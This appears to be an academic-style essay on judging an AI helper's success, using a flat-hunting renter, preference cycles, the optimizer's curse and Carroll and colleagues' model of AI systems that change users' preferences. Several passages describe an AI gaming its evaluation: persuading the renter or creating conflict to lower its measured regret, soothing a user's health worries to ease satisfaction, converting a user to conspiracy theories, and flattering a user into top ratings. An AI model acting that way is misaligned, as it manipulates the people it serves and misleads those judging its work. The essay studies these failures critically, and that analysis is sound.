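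Other philosophers have suggested that the self-torturer should plan where to stop and keep to the plan. Michael Bratman argues that someone who planned to stop at setting 25 and then went on could expect to keep going to the end and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that a rational person could go on to 26 and stop there. If 26 is acceptable and the person prefers it to 25, it is hard to see what the person did wrong. Tenenbaum and Raffman make the same objection to Duncan Macintosh's proposal to pick a stopping point at random from a safe range. A random pick gives the person somewhere to stop, but it doesn't make stopping at another safe setting a mistake.

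Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, doubts that the self-torturer's preferences really cycle. He compares the puzzle to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if it never did, five grains could be a heap. Elson thinks the claim that one more turn is always worth $10,000 is false in the same way. At some point the extra pain outweighs the money, though exactly where may be unknowable or indeterminate.

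Elson illustrates this with a precise model in which the money is worth 5 units per setting and the badness of the pain is roughly 1.333 to the power of the setting. Going from 9 to 10 adds 5 units of money and about 4.4 of pain, while going from 10 to 11 adds another 5 units of money but about 5.9 of pain. Setting 10 is therefore the best place to stop, and somebody who stops there has nothing to regret.

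The dispute is largely about whether the gains and losses from each step add up. If they do, the whole series can't be bad unless at least one step is bad. But assuming they add up means assuming a utility function. Tenenbaum and Raffman point to a smoker who faces the same small, independent chance of cancer from every cigarette. If every cigarette also gives the same pleasure, there is no point at which smoking stops being worth the risk, so under the standard theory the smoker should either always smoke or never smoke. They think it is plainly rational to smoke a few and then stop. A defender of the standard theory could reply that if the first cigarette was worth the risk, so is the next.

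The debate is unsettled. White (2017) considers both the planning answers and Tenenbaum and Raffman's answer incomplete. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore accepts that each step satisfies the person's preferences better than stopping would, but denies that they always ought to take it. None of these positions makes setting 1,000 a good result, so a judge should look at both where a series of steps led and whether the person agreed to each one.

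### Scoring only the regret above the floor

Since no agent could have got Dana's regret below 60%, we could hold the agent responsible only for the rest:

excess regret = chance that she prefers the strongest rival − regret floor

| What Dana gets | Chance she prefers the strongest rival | Excess regret |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 60% | 0 points |
| C | 70% | 10 points |
| B | 80% | 20 points |
| The maximal lottery (average) | 68% | 8 points |
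| The damp basement | 100% | 40 points |

The score doesn't require a utility function, and it can distinguish a poor choice from an impossible task. It also sets a lower standard for the agent than a rule that no other flat should tempt Dana. None of the three flats could satisfy that rule.

But the score can't separate results that are all certain to be regretted. The self-torturer always prefers some other setting, so the floor is 100%, and settings 15 and 1,000 both have an excess of zero. The score also can't separate flats A, B and C for Sam, who never varies his choice between any two of them. If a judge asks him to choose from all three at once, he takes A, which is a reason to favour A that the pairwise score doesn't reflect. For the self-torturer, the judge needs something like Tenenbaum and Raffman's requirement that the result be acceptable.

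### Estimating the floor from unstable answers

One objection is that the judge has to estimate the floor from the same unstable preferences that caused the problem. Even if Dana's rates never change, 20 answers about flats A and C would estimate her 60% with a standard error of 11 points, which is too large to separate A from C, whose regret is 70%. Reducing the error to 2.5 points would take about 380 answers to the same question, more than anyone will give.

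Careless answers also distort the floor. If Dana gives the wrong answer 10% of the time for every pair, her excess regret appears to be 8 points for C and 16 for B, instead of 10 and 20, but the order of the options stays the same. If she instead makes mistakes only when comparing B with C, and does so 30% of the time, C's regret appears to be 58%, which is lower than A's, and the judge will conclude that the agent should have chosen C.

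Error rates can differ widely between pairs of options. In *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018), Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 people 11 sets of three gambles and asked them to choose between the gambles in each pair twice. In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (2020), Birnbaum used the repeated answers to separate mistakes from real preferences. For one set, he estimated error rates of 11%, 20% and 41% for the three pairs, though these estimates have wide margins of error.

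Looking at each pair separately can also hide cycles. In an example adapted from Birnbaum, a renter prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A a third of the time. Another third of the time she has the reverse cycle, and the rest of the time she ranks the flats A, B, C. She prefers A to B, B to C and A to C two-thirds of the time each, which looks like an ordinary ranking, and the formula gives a floor of 33%. But she prefers some other flat to A two-thirds of the time.

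A judge can catch this by asking about all three pairs in one sitting and repeating all three later. In the set of gambles with the most cycles, 26 of Butler and Pogrebna's 100 participants gave the same cyclic answers both times, and Birnbaum estimated that 51% truly had that cycle. Across all 11 sets, the average for cycles in that direction was 18%.

Given this objection, a judge with a realistic number of answers shouldn't blame an agent for 10 points of excess regret. The basement's 40 points are much safer evidence. Dana never prefers the basement to A, B or C, so its regret is 100%, and a 10-point error in the estimated floor would still leave an excess of at least 30 points.

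### Raising the floor by creating conflict

A helper can also lower the excess by raising the floor. Suppose only A and B are available at first. Dana prefers A to B 80% of the time, so the floor is 20%. A helper who puts her in B leaves her with 80% regret, an excess of 60 points. If the helper then finds C, the floor rises to 60% and the excess falls to 20 points, but Dana still lives in B and still prefers A to it 80% of the time.

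Persuasion can have the same effect. Suppose Dana prefers C to A only 40% of the time, and her other rates are the usual ones. The floor is then 40%, and an agent who puts her in C has an excess of 30 points. The agent then talks so much about floor space that she prefers C to A 60% of the time. This raises the floor to 60% and cuts the excess to 10 points, although she still prefers B to C 70% of the time.

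A judge could prevent both tricks by calculating the floor from the options and preferences Dana had before the help began, but that would be unfair to an agent who finds C in good faith and then gives her A. Her regret over A rises from 20% to 60% because she now knows about a flat she often prefers, and a judge using the original floor would count all 40 extra points against the agent. The floor can also rise because she has learned something true, such as how small A's kitchen is.

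No fixed rule separates honest discoveries from conflict that the agent created to make itself look better. The judge can report the regret alongside both floors and ask what raised the floor. If a new flat raised it, Dana can say whether she had wanted a wider search. If her preferences changed, the judge also has to decide whether the earlier or later ones should count.

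## Who should judge when the help changes the person

An assistant that talks to Dana every day may change what she wants from a flat. If it gets her to care more about space, the Dana who asked for help and the Dana who later lives in flat C can disagree about whether it helped, even if both are well informed and neither is judging from a passing mood.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to disobey either the earlier Alice or the later one. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might also learn to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy once she stops worrying. The earlier Alice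 might be horrified by this, even though the later Alice would be truly satisfied.

### A model in which help can change the judge

Carroll and colleagues study such cases with what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It runs in steps. At each step the world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI takes an action a, which can change both. The model gives the probability of each result:

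T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Every cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores any step that could happen, including steps the person would live through in a different cognitive state. Dana can therefore score today a future in which somebody has talked her into loving the damp basement. A self is the person in one cognitive state. A policy is a rule for what the AI does in every situation, and a self judges a policy by adding up its own scores for all the steps.

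A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the scores of every reachable self, meaning every self that some policy could bring about. This can happen even though each self has a utility function of its own. The person is then coherent at every moment but has no single utility function for the whole period. (Dana's preference cycle is a different problem, which the model leaves out, because a self with a cycle has no R_θ.)

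Even with one larger function that takes θ as an input, somebody would still have to decide which self's opinion determines the score of each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary fixed reward function over whole histories can represent this decision once somebody has made it, but the proof doesn't help anyone make the decision.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his old views. The two Bobs score a step as follows:

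| Judge | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose each step gets its score from whoever Bob is at the time. The first conspiracy theory costs 100 points, because the original Bob is still the judge. Each later one earns 100 points, because by then the converted Bob is judging. Over H steps, the totals are:

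always show them: −100 + 100(H − 1)

never show them: 10H

Over two steps, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and converting him scores 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and converting him scores 100, and over ten steps the scores are 100 and 800. So a system that plans at least three steps ahead converts Bob, although the original Bob would score the ten steps with conversion at −1,000.

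A defender of adding up current scores could say that the original Bob should have scored conversion much lower if it were really so bad. But if he may exaggerate to block it, the converted Bob may exaggerate to secure it, and neither has a reason to stop.

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same scores as Bob's. Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news, while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. The tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. The nudge would energise her, and the energised Diana scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. The original Bob may seem the obvious judge in his case, and many people would protect him but nudge Diana. No rule that uses only the scores and the effects of each action can do both, because these are the same in both cases.

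### The man who wanted to be a poet

Letting the original self judge can also go badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He pursues this only if his AI assistant motivates him. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each step of it −10.

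The best assistant by the original Derek's scores makes him a poet and then keeps encouraging him to stay one, however much he comes to hate it. Replacing −10 with −10,000 would not change which assistant is best, because the original Derek's scores stay the same. Maximising those scores also turns Derek into someone who no longer wants to be a poet.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system could pursue when its actions may change the person. The table shows what each objective recommends for Bob, who starts with his original views, and for Derek, who starts with his ambition.

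| Who judges | What the AI maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial self | The total of all steps, scored by the self at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Current self | The total of all steps, each scored by the self at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Current self, looking one step ahead | The next step only, scored by the self at that step | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
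| Current self, with no influence allowed | The current self's total, using only policies under which the person develops as they would without the AI | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Final self | The total of all steps, scored by the self at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet, then lets him stop at the last step |
| Self without the AI | The total of all steps, each scored by the selves the person would probably have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
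| Privileged self | The total of all steps, scored by one self that somebody has picked | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| All selves | No single total: every self must score the policy at least as high as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one self and worse for none | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Letting the initial self judge is appealing because the AI gains nothing from winning over later selves, whose opinions don't count. But this can lock a person into their initial preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he happens to recover, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a cooking video game in which players come to like whatever task they do. If a player who cares only about serving soups is about to pick up an onion, a robot partner that serves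 the player's initial preferences would block the way, because the player might come to enjoy carrying onions.

Bob's case shows the problem with letting the current self judge, though this seems fair because that self is living through the moment. In the cooking game, the robot would now do the reverse and block the plates until the player comes to like onions. Every soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes onions can score more points.

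Adding up the person's current scores at each step can even favour a change that both selves oppose. Suppose the original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Each prefers inaction by 5 points. But over three steps, constant inaction totals 15, while two steps of influence followed by inaction total 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI gets a higher total by influencing the person because the changed self scores both options higher.

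Planning only one step ahead removes some of these incentives, including the one to convert Bob. It also makes the AI less capable and leaves delayed harm out of its planning. A misleading headline may please a reader today and make them distrust the service tomorrow, and a system that optimizes only for today's response will keep showing such headlines. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. If a video service always picks the video with the longest predicted viewing session and keeps retraining on the results, it can end up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

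A ban on influence is safer, but in most of the examples it leaves the AI with nothing to do. It would also rule out a tutor or a therapy chatbot whose purpose is to change how people think.

People often understand their lives better in hindsight, which is a reason to let the final self judge. But then the AI can shape the person whose judgment counts. It would convert Bob even if there were just one step, because the converted Bob scores that step at +100, while an unconverted Bob would score inaction at +10. With Derek, the AI keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop, which brings back his ambition. The ambitious Derek approves of a period that the writing Derek hated. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it and the answer may have influenced them.

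The selves a person would have become without the AI could judge the help. This allows for ordinary growth, so it avoids some of the lock-in. But people may not develop well on their own, and this standard doesn't let the AI help them develop better. It also doesn't solve Derek's case, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI.

The remaining single judge is a privileged self, such as the person as they would be if they knew more and thought faster. This is close to the idea behind informed-choice agreement, and it works if somebody picks the right self. But protecting Bob means picking his original self, and getting Diana off the couch means picking her changed self, so a general-purpose assistant would need a different rule for each kind of case.

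### Why agreement among all selves often permits only inaction

If every self must do at least as well with the help as under inaction, nobody has to choose among the selves. Nobody has to compare one self's points with another's either, because each self compares only its own total with the help to its own total under inaction.

Inaction always passes because it can't be worse than itself. Other policies often fail because one objection is enough to reject them. The original Bob scores each conspiracy theory 110 points below inaction, so he rules out every policy that includes one. The converted Bob would gain 200 points from the same step, but his gain can't offset the original Bob's loss. The tired Diana rules out the trainer's nudges in the same way.

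Some help does satisfy the rule. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. The stuck Taylor, the Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three think staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career, though the rule doesn't determine which.

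The rule counts every self that the AI could bring about, including those it never will. Oddly, this means that an assistant with more power to change people may do less for them, even if it has no intention of changing anyone. Suppose an assistant could, if it tried, make Dana love the damp basement. That possible Dana would object to leaving it, so the rule would forbid the assistant to move the actual Dana to A, B or C. It would allow a less persuasive assistant to make the same move.

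A natural fix is to count only the selves the person actually goes through. Carroll and colleagues report a similar condition from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. He required people to approve of a nudge both before and after it, because a manipulative nudge can leave them thinking they are better off. That would let the persuasive assistant move Dana out of the basement. It would still rule out the warnings that stopped Jonathan from phoning while driving, since he liked doing it beforehand.

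Carroll and colleagues point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without a settled theory of whose preferences count. They think AI systems might too, and don't conclude that these systems should do nothing. Their small, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

### Choosing to become someone else

Philosophers have faced the same problem in choices people make for themselves. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change both what a person knows and what they value. Someone who becomes a parent learns what parenthood is like, which Paul thinks they could not have known in advance. They may also come to value different things, such as evenings at home instead of parties. So before the choice, they don't know what parenthood would be worth to them, or whether to judge it by their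 present values or the ones they may come to hold.

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, asks whether AI could solve this by predicting how such a choice would turn out. A system might analyse someone's emails and posts, track how often they watch videos of babies, and predict how much they would value being a parent. But it would have to generalise either from other people, for instance by assuming that those who watch more such videos value parenthood more, or from the person's own past choices, none of which were about being a parent.

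Villiger also considers a simulation of the person, altered to represent them after becoming a parent. Talking to it might make the future self seem less like a stranger, but Villiger sees no reason to expect more from it than from talking to a real parent who was once similar to the person.

A judge who looks back knows some things that the person choosing didn't. After five years, the parent can tell the judge what parenthood is like. But the parent can't report on the childless life they would otherwise have had, and their values have still changed. Villiger argues that even perfectly accurate predictions wouldn't determine the choice, because how much weight to give present and future preferences is a normative question.

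Some philosophers think this question has no rational answer. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that big decisions can change the standards by which a person judges them, leaving no firm basis for a rational choice. Krister Bykvist suggested considering the people we could become and how each would evaluate the world they lived in. This works for Derek, who would dislike being a poet. But Carroll and colleagues object that this approach relies on the judgment of the future selves, and the converted Bob would be delighted with his world.

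### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes taking a weighted average of the utility functions a person has at different times. He distinguishes local utilities, which express what someone values at one time, from global utilities, which also give weight to what they value at other times, and argues that people should decide by their global utilities.

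Bob's numbers can illustrate a simple version. Give the original Bob a weight w and the converted Bob the rest, and let both score every step. The weighted score per step is then:

never show conspiracy theories: 10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100

always show them: −100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w

Leaving Bob alone scores higher only if w, the weight on the original Bob's scores, is above 200/310, or about 65%. With equal weights, the AI converts him, because converting him scores 0 and leaving him alone scores −45. If we halve all the converted Bob's scores, the AI leaves him alone, because that scores −20 and converting him scores −25. Halving the scores doesn't change the converted Bob's preferences, so the result depends on how we match his scale to the original Bob's.

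Nobody has an agreed way to match a person's utility scales from before and after the change. Villiger describes the same difficulty with using other people's utilities to predict one's own. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so translating between two people's scales requires at least two fixed points that both scales share, and there don't seem to be any. Two selves of one person may be easier to compare because they share memories, but the converted Bob may remember his old opinions as naive.

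Weights can also change along with the person. Suppose the original Bob gives himself 70% of the weight, so the AI leaves him alone. He then comes across conspiracy theories elsewhere, and the converted Bob gives the original only 30%. An AI that uses Bob's latest weights would now show him more of them. If it plans ahead, it also has a reason to influence the weights, as it did with the scores. Carroll and colleagues worry more generally that reassessing the weights at every decision can make plans inconsistent, even if each set of weights is reasonable.

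They also doubt that weights and utilities can be separated. When the original Bob gives conspiracy theories −100, he may already have considered how happy he would be as a believer and decided that it shouldn't count. Averaging in the converted Bob's scores would then count that happiness anyway. Paul wasn't convinced by Pettigrew's framework either. Still, anyone who uses it to favour one self has to say by how much, and a judge can check whether the verdict stays the same across a range of weights, which it doesn't for Bob, given the numbers above.

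### Whether the change itself was legitimate

A judge could look at how the person changed instead of choosing between the earlier and later selves. This could distinguish Bob from Diana, whose scores are identical. If the AI converted Bob with false claims, his new preferences rest on mistakes, and anyone can check the claims without deciding whether the original Bob was wiser. Carroll and colleagues mention an objective that would score every step as the person would if their beliefs were correct, so the AI would gain nothing by deceiving them.

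Truth can't be the only test, though. The trainer doesn't tell Diana anything she didn't know. Exercise changes how she feels, so a rule that allowed only changes caused by new information would forbid the trainer's help, along with most music lessons and much therapy. And an AI could get Dana to prefer large flats by making only accurate remarks about floor space.

Another test is whether the person wanted to change. Diana may have hired the trainer because she wished she felt like exercising more often, while Bob never wished to believe in conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't let people directly score the change from one self to another, and say that adding this might capture legitimacy better. But wishes about one's own wants can change too. The economist David George argued that they usually stay the same when ordinary preferences change, and that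 we can still assess a change as long as the two don't change together. The test would fail if persuasion made someone both want a thing and feel glad to want it.

Kanwal and Tran, who build on this model, think the debate focuses too much on which values should count and too little on how people form them. They also point out that institutions already shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to make children fairer and more tolerant, public health campaigns try to make people dislike smoking, and doctors distinguish an autonomous refusal of treatment from one produced by coercion or illness. Those practices offer workable standards, but each depends on a view about which changes are good, and people who reject that view will reject the standard.

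Comparing the change with what would have happened without the AI has similar problems. Kanwal and Tran argue that no design is neutral, since every design makes some actions easier and others harder. A service that must show people something may not have the option of doing nothing. In the example of the misleading headlines, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Development without AI may be no better a standard, because advertising, poverty and other people's prejudices also shape what people want.

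A record of how someone's preferences changed can't show by itself whether the help succeeded. Keswani and colleagues note that data collected over time can reveal whether and how preferences change, but a shift towards the AI's predictions can look like success. Villiger, citing the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, describes how a film service could get better at predicting its users' choices by changing their taste. It keeps recommending a kind of film that a viewer finds only moderately enjoyable, the viewer keeps watching because searching for something else takes effort, and familiarity makes them like it more.

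A judge can condemn some changes without deciding which self is right, for instance when the AI lied, hid what it was doing or ignored a clear refusal. If the AI did none of these things, the judge can conclude less. Suppose Alice came to care less about her health after thinking about it for a year, and her assistant never soothed her or tried to influence her. Nothing is wrong with how she changed, but she had told the assistant to refuse exactly the order she is now placing.

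## Which way of helping each criterion favours, and when the verdict is circular

After deciding whose judgement counts, a judge still has to decide what to measure, and this can determine which way of helping looks best. Suppose three equally honest and competent agents each use a different fallback strategy: one asks Dana what she wants, one follows what she enjoys, and one defers to her choice. They may end up with three different flats, and each agent may do best by a different criterion.

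### How the three strategies compare

In this table, "favoured" marks the strategy most likely to do well by a criterion when nobody is gaming it.

| Criterion | Asking | Following enjoyment | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's choices | People may say they want one thing and pick another | People sometimes pick what they expect to enjoy less | Favoured: the person picked the result |
| Informed-choice agreement | Favoured, if the helper informs the person before asking | A trial teaches things a fact sheet can't, but only about how the option feels | Repeats any mistake the person makes through ignorance |
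| Enjoyment | People often mispredict what they will enjoy | Favoured: the helper aims at what the judge records | People mispredict, and also choose for other reasons |
| Reported satisfaction | Favoured: the helper knows what the person will look for when rating | The person may enjoy the trial and still miss something they wanted | Some people like deciding alone, others wanted more help |
| Retrospective endorsement | People can recognise their own reasons, but somebody else made the choice | The person may not think enjoyment was a good enough reason | Favoured: people tend to like things more once they have chosen them |
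| Regret | Patients who felt consulted had less regret | A trial is easy to undo, but shows people what they will be giving up | Feeling responsible for a choice makes regret more likely |

The entry for choices and deferring is true almost by definition, because under Bernheim and Rangel's rule an agent who leaves the choice to Dana can hardly fail unless the judge excludes her choice as a mistake.

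The entries favouring enjoyment and asking rest mostly on argument. An agent who aims at what the judge will record should usually get more of it than one who aims at something else, but this assumes that a trial weekend is a good guide to a year in the flat. An agent who has asked Dana what she wants should know what she will have in mind when she rates the result. These are only tendencies, and the strategies will often lead to the same option. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, people usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier.

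Informed-choice agreement depends on when the helper gives information. If the agent asks Dana what matters before mentioning the bar under flat C, she may talk only about rent, commuting and space, because it hasn't occurred to her that noise could be a problem. The agent then picks C, and a truthful fact sheet the next day comes too late. If the agent mentions the bar first, Dana can add quiet to her list. An agent who defers would also do better by informing her first, so this criterion favours informing first more strongly than it favours asking over deferring.

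Regret doesn't clearly favour any of the three strategies, but it does favour caution and reversible steps whichever one the helper uses. People needn't go on regretting a move they can undo, and they may not find out what they missed if they never move. This rests mostly on argument. The photography students who could still swap their prints liked them less than those who couldn't, and the British prostate cancer survey couldn't show that consultation prevents regret.

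### Does choosing make people endorse the result?

The entry linking deferring to retrospective endorsement has the most experimental support. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs that avoid mistaking existing preferences for ones that choosing created. Choosing still shifted people's ratings towards the chosen item by an average of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence that publication bias explained the result.

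The effect may last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which people chose between similar holiday destinations. They rated the ones they chose as more desirable immediately afterwards and three years later, but not when a computer had told them which to choose. If that carries over to housing, an agent who lets Dana choose B could get more endorsement than one who chooses B for her, even though she lives in the same flat.

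One explanation is that people infer what they like partly from what they have chosen, as *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo and concludes that she must like it, having forgotten that she was in a rush that day or that the shampoo was on offer.

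Their own experiment found no such effect. They had people choose between a lottery for real money and an alternative that they had randomly made clearly better or clearly worse. People who wanted more money therefore took or rejected the original lottery because of the random assignment rather than their tastes. The participants then chose between the original lottery and a new one, each with its own advantages. If choosing something makes people like it more, those who had taken the original lottery the first time should have taken it more often in the second choice than those who had rejected it. The two groups took it at almost the same rate.

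The two findings are compatible. In the lottery experiment, the initial choice involved no sacrifice, whereas in much of the psychological research, people had to give up one attractive thing for another. Dana's choice is closer to the latter, since every flat is worse than the others in some way. But Alós-Ferrer and Granic also point out that this research often relies on ratings of vaguely described, hypothetical options, and that a higher rating may not lead to different choices. So the evidence gives a reason to expect people to approve more when the agent defers, but it doesn't show that deferring finds them better flats.

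### When every agent passes their own test

The agents disagree in an invented version of Dana's case. She makes her usual choices between pairs of flats, but when offered all three she most often takes B, which has the middle rent.

| Flat | Dana's rating when asked (0 to 10) | Average enjoyment in trials (−5 to +5) | How often she takes it from all three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 8 | +0.5 | 30% |
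| B | 6 | +1.0 | 45% |
| C | 7 | +2.0 | 25% |

The agent who asks Dana finds her flat A, the agent who follows her enjoyment finds her flat C, and the agent who defers to her choices finds her flat B. Each can truthfully report that her flat came first on the measure they used. But A came last for enjoyment, B came last in her ratings, and C came last in her choices.

These verdicts are circular because each agent's success follows from using the same signal to pick the flat and to judge it. This can happen because of random error in the measurements, or because the strategy and the criterion define success in the same way. More data can correct only the random error.

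### Selection on noise

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, study what happens when somebody estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three flats are equally good by some measure, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero across all three flats. But the agent picks the flat with the highest score, whose error is the largest of the three, and on average this error is

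3 / (2√π) ≈ 0.85

The chosen flat therefore looks 0.85 points too good, although nobody biased the scores. The average excess grows with the number of options, from 0.56 with two equally good flats to 1.54 with ten, so an agent who looks at more flats can report a better score without finding a better flat.

When the flats differ more in true value, the highest score is more likely to belong to the best one and is less inflated by luck. According to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), if the true values of three options are one point apart, the highest score belongs to the best option 73% of the time and is on average 0.54 too high. (The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.) With gaps of three points, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The distortion is therefore largest when the options are close, as they seem to be for Dana.

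Noise could explain why the three agents disagree. If all three flats are equally good by every measure and the errors are independent, the three measures will rank three different flats first 22% of the time (6 of the 27 equally likely combinations).

Measuring the chosen flat again removes the excess. The new error has nothing to do with why the agent picked the flat, so it averages zero. If a repeat of all three measurements again puts A first in Dana's ratings, C first for enjoyment and B first in her choices, luck is an unlikely explanation, because equally good flats would produce the same three winners again only one time in 27 (about 4%).

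The new measurement must be independent of the first. If Dana remembers giving A an 8, she may say 8 again to be consistent. If both trial weekends in C fall on bank holidays when the bar is closed, the second repeats the error of the first. Remeasuring corrects only the score, so if the agent picked the wrong flat, Dana still lives there.

A single choice can be a fluke too. When Dana chooses between only flats A and B, she takes B just 20% of the time. An agent who offers her the pair on a day she takes B can report that she got the flat she chose, even though she would probably take A if offered the same pair a month later.

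Selection can also make one strategy look better than another if a judge compares ratings from before and after the help. When the agent picks the flat with the highest rating, its next rating will tend to be lower, even if the flat is just as good as Dana first thought. When Dana chooses between two flats she has rated equally, her next rating of the one she chooses will tend to be higher, even if choosing it didn't change what she likes, as Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*.

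In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although a narrower version holds. But a simulation is enough to show that the problem can occur. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated people whose true preferences never changed. Each simulated person rated 80 items, chose between items with the same rating, and rated everything again. Over 10,000 repetitions, the chosen items ended up rated higher than the rejected ones.

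This gap grows when the first ratings are noisier, because items with the same rating can then differ more in how much the person really likes them, and the choice reveals more. Noise in the choice shrinks the gap by making the choice less informative. Choices between a liked and a disliked item produced hardly any gap, because the first ratings had already shown which one the person preferred.

A judge who looked only at changes in ratings could therefore conclude that asking disappoints people and deferring pleases them, even though neither strategy had any effect. Comparing only the new ratings avoids this mistake.

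### Shared definition

Suppose the agents repeat their measurements until no noise remains. Dana rates A highest in every interview, always feels best in C, and still takes B most often from the full set. Each agent's flat necessarily still comes first on that agent's own measure.

Suppose a helper picks the option that scores highest on some measure, and we judge the help by the same measure. Then no other option can beat the one picked, whatever the measure is. An agency could put every client in the available flat with the lowest street number, judge its success by street numbers, and get a perfect result. Better data would help it find the lowest number more reliably, but wouldn't show that low numbers are good for anyone.

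A judge can check whether a verdict is circular by asking what result would have counted as a failure. If a helper who carries out the strategy correctly can't fail, a success shows only that they carried it out correctly. That is still useful to know if the helper might have misheard Dana or mixed up the keys, but it doesn't show that asking was better than deferring.

A strategy and a criterion can partly overlap. If Dana rates A on the day the agent picks it from her answers, her rating adds almost no new evidence. A rating after a year there adds more, because she has learned about the neighbours and the boiler and could have rated it badly. But if Dana always gives high marks to anything cheap, both ratings will favour A, and neither will show whether she should have given more weight to the 50-minute commute.

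Similarly, a larger trial of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would have measured users' approval more precisely, but wouldn't have shown whether approval was a good sign.

### When respecting a choice is the aim

The agent who defers could reply that nothing is wrong with this circularity. If the point of the help was to let Dana choose, then it is right to check whether she got what she chose. Whether this reply works depends on why we defer to people, and Thoma distinguishes several reasons. One is that people's own attitudes determine what is good for them. Another is that those attitudes are our best evidence of it. A third is that deferring respects their autonomy, or keeps the state neutral between different ideas of a good life, even if people are wrong about what is good for them.

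If Dana's choice is only evidence, the reply fails, because checking the choice of B against itself can't show whether that evidence is accurate.

The reply is much stronger if the aim is to respect Dana's autonomy. The criterion then concerns how the agent behaved, and the agent can fail it by hiding A, lying about the heating or signing a lease without her. A judge can therefore conclude that the agent respected Dana's choice without knowing whether she is happy in B.

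But this defence supports only a limited claim. If an agency reports that 94 of 100 tenants got the flat they chose, that may be good evidence that it respected their choices. If it then says that it made those 94 tenants better off, it is again treating choice as evidence of welfare, and the original objection applies.

Suppose instead that Dana's attitudes determine what is good for her. Her choices then matter because they express her desires, but her desires may not rank the flats. Thoma considers the argument that a rational person whose desires don't settle a ranking should pick one arbitrarily and stick to it to avoid being exploited. Even if that is right, an arbitrary ranking wouldn't show that the lower-ranked options serve the person's desires worse. So the agent who defers can say that B was one acceptable way to balance what Dana wants, but not that A would have been a mistake.

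Other agents can use the same defence. If enjoyment is what makes a life go well, the agent who follows enjoyment is also right to judge the result by enjoyment. Two agents can then find Dana different flats and both succeed by their own aims, so one agent's success doesn't count against the other. To decide between them, we need a reason other than the scores to prefer one aim.

The defence is more plausible for some criteria than for others. Many people would want Dana to make her own decision about where to live even if somebody else could choose better, and many would value her enjoyment for its own sake. A satisfaction rating seems different because it matters mainly as evidence. If an agent flattered Dana into giving five stars and nothing else in her life improved, it is hard to see what the agent would have achieved. Circularity is therefore harder to excuse when an agent relies on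 ratings.

### Letting the person choose the criterion

Perhaps Dana should decide how to judge the help. This fits one justification for deference that Thoma describes, which is that rules and institutions must be justifiable to each citizen whose life they govern. If we want to justify the agent's work to Dana, it makes sense to use a standard she accepts.

But letting Dana choose the criterion is another way of deferring to her. Anyone who doubts that her choice of a flat shows what is good for her can have the same doubt about her choice of a criterion. If she picks the criterion that favours deferring, and the agent who deferred then passes, the verdict is circular because it assumes that her choices show what is good for her, both in selecting the criterion and in applying it.

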